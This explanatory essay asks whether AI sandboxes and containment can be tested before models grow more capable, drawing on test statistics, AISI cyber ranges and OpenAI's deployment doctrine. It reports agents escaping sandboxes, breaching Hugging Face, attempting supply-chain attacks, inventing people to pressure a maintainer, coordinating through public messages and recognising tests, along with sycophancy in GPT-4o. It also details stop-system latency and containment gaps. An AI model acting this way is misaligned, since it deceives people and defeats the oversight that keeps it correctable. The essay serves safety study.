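# Must AI systems become more capable before containment can be tested?

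## The question and the terms it depends on

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system tries to do. It usually relies on a sandbox, a computing environment in which a system can run code without access to other systems. A developer might have a sandbox that no model has ever left, and then train a model that is better at finding software weaknesses than any before it. One side holds that the sandbox's record meant little until such a model existed, and that the developer can learn whether the sandbox works only by running the model in it. The other side answers that this would be the worst time to discover that the sandbox doesn't work.

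This case resembles a real one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's own rules. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

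### Models, agents and sandboxes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, defined frontier models as highly capable general models whose abilities could be enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The first definition is more useful for questions about testing, because the purpose of a test is often to find out whether a model is dangerous.

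An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, perhaps thousands of times. Containment matters much more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's commands take effect directly, while a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens.

Agents gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer decides how to score attempts but doesn't specify how the model should achieve a high score, so the model can learn methods that nobody intended. Because the model practises by running code on real computers, the developer needs a sandbox long before it has a product to release.

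A sandbox may consist of a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a physical one), tight limits on permissions, and network rules that block outside connections. OpenAI now combines all three and keeps the training environments of its frontier models off the live internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety practices.

Monitoring means watching a model's actions, and where possible its reasoning, to detect and stop unwanted behaviour. Most of it is automated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Probes check a model's internal activity for warning signs, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in. The remaining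 alerts go to human responders.

### From training to release

The safeguards on a model change at each stage on its way to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns sandboxes to the research stage; alignment testing and close monitoring to internal deployment; and protection against both misuse and misbehaviour at scale to external deployment.

Research covers training and most evaluation. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before people get access to it. Developers also run these tests on unfinished models during training.

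Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff use a model for practical work, before or without public release. It may loosen containment more than any other step. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can let a model at this stage reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. The model is then working outside the sandbox, with permission, before any customer has seen it, and the company relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring than on isolation.

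Public release extends access to ordinary users and to deployers, which are organisations that build the model into their own services. The release date is a poor guide to when the danger begins, and developers' rules now reflect this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deployment of a model at its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Such rules are if-then commitments, promises to apply a stated safeguard once a stated capability appears.

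OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI says it is building towards them, and concedes that making them equally rigorous for AI is hard.

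### Where systems stood in late 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure was soon out of date. By July, OpenAI's staff had been using a model built for long-running tasks, and in the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape from their sandbox and their breach of that company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

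Another escape followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The number of such events is disputed. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general claims that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

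Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He runs Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, so he has an interest in the claim, though he made it while arguing that the industry should slow down.

### What counts as containment

Under this definition, containment must work "whatever the system tries to do". A network with no route to the internet meets that requirement, but an instruction to stay off the internet does not, because it works only if the model complies.

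Monitoring counts as containment if it can halt a run, but not if it only produces a log that somebody reads a week later. OpenAI's Control Room, a central stopping system, can halt runs. As The Insider describes it, every research task has its own identifier, and the engine that runs the model has to get permission from the service before it produces output. Once a person or a monitoring model has stopped the task, the service denies permission. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the engine temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models get no permission until it recovers. The system works without the model's cooperation, but a person or a monitor has to detect the problem before a task can be stopped.

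Alignment, by contrast, concerns what a system tries to do. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment as any behaviour that is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. A model may do no harm outside its sandbox either because the sandbox is secure or because the model is well aligned. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

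Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. They include training the model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, and filters that block the answer if the model gives one anyway. Amodei also separates misuse from loss of control. In his view, whether criminals can use a model depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while whether humans lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A developer may weaken some safeguards to run a test, as OpenAI did in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident, where it wanted to measure its models' full cyber abilities. With those safeguards reduced, the evaluations relied more on isolation to prevent harm.

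"Containment" can also mean, more widely, keeping a technology from spreading through the world. *Frontier AI regulation* named this difficulty as one of the main regulatory problems of frontier AI. A technology can spread through distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of a first. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model can pick up the first one's abilities without its protections. A perfect sandbox would not prevent this, because the outputs leave through ordinary use. The question of whether containment can be tested concerns the narrow sense, which covers a particular system and the limits around it.

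### What "evolve further" can mean

People who say that AI systems must "evolve further" before containment tests mean anything may be making any of three claims.

They may mean that systems must become more capable, able to do harder things when they try. A stronger model might find a flaw in the sandbox software that every earlier model missed. Developers measure capability with evaluations. OpenAI's November essay favoured perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the main basis for capability thresholds, alongside other tests. Perplexity is an indirect measure for containment, because a general score may not closely track a model's skill at breaking out of sandboxes.

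People may also use "more capable" to mean more autonomous, so that a system acts for longer without a person checking, or with more tools and wider permissions. A developer can raise autonomy without training anything new, by extending a time limit or giving the system access to a code repository. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A boundary that withstands ten minutes of light probing may not withstand two days of it.

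The remaining possibility is that systems must be used by more people and in more settings. The model itself may not change, but it would encounter a wider variety of requests, software and chance circumstances, many of which no tester would have thought to set up.

These claims have different practical consequences. If the tests need a more capable model, a developer has to train one but can keep it confined. If they need a more autonomous one, looser permissions inside the company might be enough. Only the claim about wide use requires releasing the system to the public, so an argument for building a stronger model doesn't by itself justify releasing it.

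### What "real feedback" can mean

Real feedback is evidence about a safety measure from a system acting under the conditions the measure is meant for. Five kinds of evidence could count as real feedback.

Laboratory tests, in which researchers put a model in a constructed situation and record what happens, are the easiest to repeat. The weak point of these tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

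In red-teaming, people or models try to defeat a safeguard, and their success rates can be compared before and after it is updated. When OpenAI had automated attackers try to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. That safeguard protects against people trying to steal the reasoning, but researchers can use the same method to test a sandbox by asking a model to break out. A low success rate is weak evidence that a safeguard would stop an attacker with abilities the red team lacked.

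In monitored internal use, a developer gives a model real work and real access and watches what it does. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited use of its long-running model had exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Outsiders are beginning to see some of this evidence too. ITPro reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

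Public use brings the greatest variety of users, including malicious ones whom no company would hire as testers. Accidents, the last of the five, are unplanned escapes and breaches. They show conclusively that a measure failed under real conditions, but they cause damage, and the developer can't choose when they happen.

The definition doesn't support ranking these from artificial to real, with the laboratory at the bottom. A training sandbox is meant to hold models during training, so an ordinary training run can produce real feedback on it without any outside users. This happened in September, when the model got through the DNS error. A safeguard against misuse by the public may be hard to test without the public.

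### The two positions

The dispute overlaps with the political argument over how fast AI should advance, but the two are separate. Someone could believe that only stronger models allow informative tests and still want those models to arrive slowly. In the political argument, Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a halt. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

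According to the first position, developers can learn how to make containment and other safety measures work only from real feedback, and that feedback means little until systems are capable enough to seriously test the measures. Systems therefore had to become more capable before anyone could know which measures work, and in some versions of this view they still need to. The best-known version is OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and using what developers learn from each one to make the next one safer.

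The second position has two versions. In one, feedback comes too late because the lead time, from the first clear sign of a problem to having a working safeguard in place, is longer than the time left before the problem does serious harm. The other concerns the first critical try, which is the first time a safety measure must hold against a system that could cause irreversible catastrophe if the measure fails. If it fails then, nobody will be able to use the lesson.

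## When a containment test tells you anything

People who want more capable systems before they trust a containment test argue that a clean record proves little if only weak models produced it. Probability theory supports this argument up to a point. The fact that a barrier held is evidence that it is sound only if the tested system would probably have found any flaw.

### What a clean result is worth

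Suppose a developer has 1,000 sandboxes, half of which have a flaw that would let a capable system escape. The developer tests every sandbox with a weak model that has a 2% chance of exposing a flaw where there is one. The model exposes about 10 of the 500 flawed sandboxes. The other 490 pass, as do the 500 sound ones, so 490 of the 990 clean results, or 49.5%, come from flawed sandboxes. The share was 50% before the test, so the developer learns almost nothing from a clean result. A stronger model with a 90% chance of exposing a flaw would miss only 50 flawed sandboxes, and their share of the clean results would fall to 50 in 550, or 9.1%.

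To put this generally, let p be the probability of a flaw before the test, and d the probability that the test exposes the flaw if there is one. After a clean test, the probability of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, with the added assumption that a sound sandbox never fails the test. The table applies it to three starting points, using illustrative numbers.

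| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a clean test, d = 0.02 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 81.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |

If the builders were careless and the containment was 90% likely to have a flaw, passing a test that catches nine flaws in ten still leaves a nearly even chance that it has one.

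Capability only partly determines d. The system needs the skill to find the flaw, but it also has to try and have enough time, and somebody has to notice the breach. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met given the ones before it, d is only 41%. A model that recognises the test may not try, and a breach that nobody notices is recorded as successful containment.

The claim that feedback means little until systems are capable applies only to tests that the sandbox passes. If a model escapes, however weak it is, the escape proves that the sandbox has a flaw. So it makes sense to test sandboxes with weak models early, even though passing such a test can't show that a sandbox is secure.

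### Counting clean runs

A tester who can't estimate d can still put an upper bound on the escape rate by counting runs without an escape. Suppose a system escapes in some fraction q of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no escapes in n runs is then (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true escape rate were higher than that, the tester would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one escape. So when n runs produce no escapes, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate per run is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

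By this rule, 300 clean runs put the escape rate below about 1%, and claiming a rate below one in a million requires about three million clean runs. Ten clean runs, a common number in expensive tests, are compatible with an escape rate as high as 26%. That figure is calculated exactly because the rule is less accurate for small numbers of runs.

Repeating a test makes it less likely that a capable model misses a flaw through bad luck, but it doesn't help if the model is unable to find the flaw. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has the skill to find a certain flaw. A thousand runs will almost certainly reveal the flaw if the model has the skill, but no number of runs will reveal it if the model doesn't. So d for the whole series can't exceed 2%, and the developer is back at 49.5%. The rule of three would still give a correct and very low bound on how often *this* model escapes, but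 that bound wouldn't apply to the next model.

The bound is just as specific to the setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, measured how often GPT-6 Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked simulated open-source software projects. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the work by the security company Socket, this happened in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't address whether the model could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the researchers explicitly forbade internet use. The model was the same in both cases. A tester who ran only 100 tests, all with the stricter instructions, would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no attacks.

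A test's result also depends on how much work the model is allowed to do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) than evaluators normally allow. On several benchmarks, including cybersecurity, the models kept improving well past the normal budgets. A failure at a small budget may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens. Newer models also make better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can underestimate each generation by more than the last.

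AISI caps its shorter cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over the years, and that without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their limit. The cap is sensible for drawing a trend line, but capped tests are a poor way to show that a barrier is safe, because a real escape attempt has no such cap unless the developer enforces one.

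Many published safety tests don't make these limits clear. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They recommend calling such a figure an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, because it describes resistance to particular prompts. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks covered only risks the designers had defined in advance, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most of the review's examples concern harmful or biased answers rather than sandboxes, but testing only for predefined risks would do more damage in containment, where the flaw that matters is usually one the designers missed.

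### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI has run the best public experiments on how a model's capability changes what we can learn from a test. They test attack rather than containment, since the model starts inside a simulated company network and tries to take it over. But the model has to get past a series of barriers, and the skills this takes overlap with those it would need to escape a sandbox.

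The first of these simulations, which AISI calls cyber ranges, is The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, spread over four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The designers planted the weaknesses, so they know a route exists. There are no human defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

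AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A typical run of Opus 4.6 therefore gave no information about the second half of the network, because the result would have looked the same whether those later barriers were strong or useless. Coverage falls quickly over a long series of steps. If a model passes each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it reaches the last of 32 steps in only about 4% of runs. At 95% per step, it gets there in 20% of runs, about five times as often.

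A model's failure to complete a range is easy to misread. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview didn't complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, and AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show any weakness at attacking industrial systems. The reason a model gets stuck can also be unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. The record of steps didn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

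Soon afterwards AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes luck less likely. If the improvement is real, a developer can't assume a test result holds even for the next version of the same model.

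Planting weaknesses also lets a developer estimate d. On The Last Ones, a single run of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint had about a 30% chance of getting all the way through. If the runs are independent, ten of them have a 97% chance of at least one success. Ten runs of Opus 4.6 produced none. A developer could calibrate a sandbox test by hiding known flaws in a copy of the sandbox and seeing how many the model finds before deciding how much weight to give a clean result on the real sandbox. The estimate would be too high if the hidden flaws were easier to find than the natural ones.

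### A network with no planted route

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, removes that last difficulty because nobody planted a route through it. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research networks, automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models received a goal and administrative control of the research network, but no hints.

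AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An infrastructure fault cut short one further run.

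Anyone who had tested this network with Sol alone would have seen a perfect record, which would have been accurate but nearly useless as evidence about Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that the range "was solved the first time we used it".

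The runs also show how much the effort allowed can affect a test's result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have ended that run about 3% of the way through. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped each run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as clean. At $168 a run, the three million runs that the rule of three requires for a one-in-a-million claim would cost about $500 million.

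The result has limits. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' stronger protections wasn't running, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the range's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and it's hard to say how much of their success depended on it. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI, however, regards the results as a floor because it expects the models can do more than they showed.

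Astra is also a weak tester of some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the commercial evaluator Irregular, describes a model that consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. This is good evidence that the hardened targets can withstand Astra, but much weaker evidence about later models, for the same reason that Sol's failures were.

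A containment test can be informative even though stronger models are on the way, because a barrier has to hold a particular system, and a tester at least as capable as that system is good enough. With enough runs and a real effort, a developer can use today's model to test the sandbox built for it, but can't clear that sandbox in advance for next year's model. Whether AI must become more capable before a barrier can be tested therefore depends on which system the developer wants it to hold.

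### What needs a capable system and what doesn't

Many containment checks don't depend on how capable the tester is. An engineer can find out whether a network is cut off by running an ordinary program inside it that tries to connect to the outside. To check the logs, the engineer can perform a known action and see whether the logs record it. A harmless program that runs forever is enough to test whether a shutdown works and how long it takes. For the simple fault that each of these checks targets, d is close to 1, and no AI is needed. The same goes for checking who holds which permissions and whether anybody is watching a run while it happens.

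Developers can do all of this without better models, so immature technology is no excuse for skipping it. Somebody could, at least in principle, have found the setup mistake in Zero Energy by comparing the router's settings with the intended design before any model ran. But specialists worked for five months without catching it, so people don't always find the faults that they could find without a capable system.

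Capable models can help find flaws in containment. Over two weeks, AISI staff used a range of frontier models to search for misconfigurations in a staging copy of the institute's research platform. They found several real problems, including a previously undiscovered cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Other questions do need a capable system or a substitute for one. Finding unknown weaknesses is the clearest case. An engineer can write a program to check for a fault someone has thought of, but Zero Energy had no planted route to check for. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. Human experts can supply some of this skill, and could before any model had it, but they are expensive and can't work around the clock in hundreds of copies.

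A model's persistence also affects what a containment test can show. Earlier OpenAI models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the company's long-running model often kept looking for a way around them. A barrier that worked because models gave up would have passed every test until the long-running model was tested.

Coordination among agents is hard to test with weak systems because weak systems may not coordinate. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did coordinate, and AISI saw a smaller example in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent working on a cybersecurity challenge left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the instructions. Isolating each agent from AISI's internal systems did not prevent this because the agents communicated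 through a public website.

Some safeguards can be only partly tested with a harmless program. Engineers can use one to confirm that OpenAI's central stopping system halts a run within 35 seconds, but not to find out whether that is fast enough, which depends on how much damage a model can do in that time. Similarly, they can confirm that a log records every command without learning whether a monitor would recognise a dangerous sequence of commands.

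### The danger in the test itself

In a realistic test, a system usually exposes a flaw by escaping through it, which happens with probability p × d. With p at 50%, the weak model from the first example escapes in 1% of tests and the strong one in 45%. Greater capability therefore makes the test both more informative and more dangerous. To get the information without the risk, a developer needs a second barrier behind the one being tested, and that barrier would have to contain the same capable system.

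Testers often switch off the model's safeguards, which adds to the danger. They do this because if the model refuses to attack a barrier, the test measures the refusal, not the barrier's strength.

AISI's July incident shows how this can go wrong. The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. The developers' filters against cyberattacks were disabled, and the agents had access to the open internet because they needed to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said that in several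 cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

As AISI stresses, this was not a sandbox escape. The agents had permission to use the internet, and none tried to break out into the institute's own systems. This is only weak evidence that the sandbox was secure. Agents that already have internet access have little reason to test the sandbox, so d was probably low for any flaw in it.

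AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation live. The institute also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. After this and similar incidents, the NCSC warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

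AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, is adding live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. That last check matters because some of the July prompts had wrongly led agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. The Zero Energy runs took place offline while AISI separately monitored the models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. The runs tested the complicated barriers inside the simulated company. The lack of an internet connection protected everyone else, and it is simple enough for an engineer to check without a capable model.

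An offline test can't show how a model would treat real people and websites. To work around this, AISI simulated open-source projects when it tested Astra's conduct towards them, so the maintainers the model tried to deceive didn't exist. This protects the public, but the results carry over to the real world only if the model would have behaved the same way with real maintainers.

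## The case for learning from more capable systems in use

An offline test can't show how a model behaves with real people, and no tester can think of everything that people will ask of it. OpenAI built its safety strategy, iterative deployment, around these limits. The strategy began as a way to release language models carefully, but its reasoning is now the main argument that AI had to become more capable before anybody could learn to make it safe.

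### From GPT-3 to the call for a slower pace

OpenAI opened GPT-3, an early large language model, to outside developers in June 2020. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company later stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

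In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed a general strategy of releasing weaker versions of the technology first, so that society would not have only "one shot to get it right". That April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that developers can learn only a limited amount in the laboratory, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

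Anthropic also argued for working with capable models, but put less emphasis on customers. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gave several reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that can come only from large models. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. In July, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate committee that the danger and the solution are often "coupled", so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safeguards and to warn others.

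Amodei has since changed his view of the proper pace. In January 2026, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, although, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he also thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. By September, he was calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), citing AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face incident. In November, he still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable. Events had changed his mind about slowing down, much as they should under the doctrine, but he had ruled out a slowdown less than eight months earlier.

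### The argument in five premises

OpenAI, Anthropic and others each defend parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Theory and laboratory tests don't foresee the important failures.
2. Weak systems don't show the failures of strong ones.
3. Progress is continuous enough for lessons from one system to carry over to the next.
4. AI spreads through society slowly enough for people to correct mistakes.
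5. Developers will apply the lessons.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, developers need feedback from capable systems. But that feedback will make later systems safer only if its lessons stay relevant, arrive in time and change what developers do, so the argument needs premises 3, 4 and 5 as well. It also needs each failure to be visible and survivable, and its strongest critics say that failures won't always be.

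### Premise 1: what tests miss

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automated evaluations generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

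The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its review, block launches over behavioural problems even when user ratings looked good, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

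Two days of wide use exposed a failure that the whole review had missed. But OpenAI already knew the failure was possible. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its written rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had listed it among the known faults of AI systems two years earlier. OpenAI could have built a test for it before the launch.

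Feedback from real users can measure the wrong thing, and in this case it may also have helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied on users' approval, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too agreeable.

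Experience with GPT-3 supports the premise better. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. When it ran a pilot study of longer answers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. Researchers would have struggled to settle this in a laboratory because it depended on what abusers would choose to do.

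The premise is strongest for failures like this one, which depend on a large and varied public. An escape from a sandbox depends mostly on the model and the sandbox, and a developer has both in-house. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI similarly says it relies on extensive testing before launch for severe risks it already knows about, while real-world use helps it spot subtler problems such as changes in tone.

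### Premise 2: what weak systems can't show

In 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models, by contrast, as an almost endless gold mine of insight.

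Amodei is right that some behaviour appears only in strong models. Nobody could have studied how a swarm of agents coordinates an attack when agents could barely finish a task. But the comparison exaggerates how little researchers could learn from the models of 2023. In March of that year, Amodei's company, Anthropic, reported that AI systems had already shown dishonesty, sycophancy and a stated desire for power, and suggested that some of these faults might be representative of problems in human-level AI.

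The comparison also concerns alignment, while much of what Amodei now wants to do with extra time is other work. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities: operational excellence, which includes monitoring and sandboxing; alignment; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and testing. The table roughly divides each into what developers could have prepared in 2023 and what had to wait.

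| Priority | Possible in 2023 | Needed stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Offline sandboxes, complete logs, tested shutdowns, live alerts | Finding the weaknesses that only a skilled agent would exploit |
| Alignment | Research on dishonesty and sycophancy in chatbots | Research on deception and cheating by agents |
| Interpretability | Early tools for reading a model's internal activity | Trying those tools on models capable of sophisticated deception |
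| Testing | Access rules and contracts for outside evaluators | Tests that hold up when a model recognises them |

Most of the operations column was ordinary engineering that didn't need stronger models. The rules for outsiders didn't need them either, and companies were already proposing some of these rules. In February 2023, OpenAI called for independent audits before new systems were released and for public standards on when to stop a training run. A month later, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation check. Anthropic didn't commit to giving outside evaluators employee-like access until September 2026, though nothing about the models of 2023 prevented a company from working out how to provide it.

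A better argument for Amodei's position is that companies and governments will tolerate only a limited delay. If they will accept one year of slowdown, researchers may learn more from a year with today's models than from a year with GPT-4. This is a reason to save the pause for later, but a developer can build and test a sandbox without pausing development.

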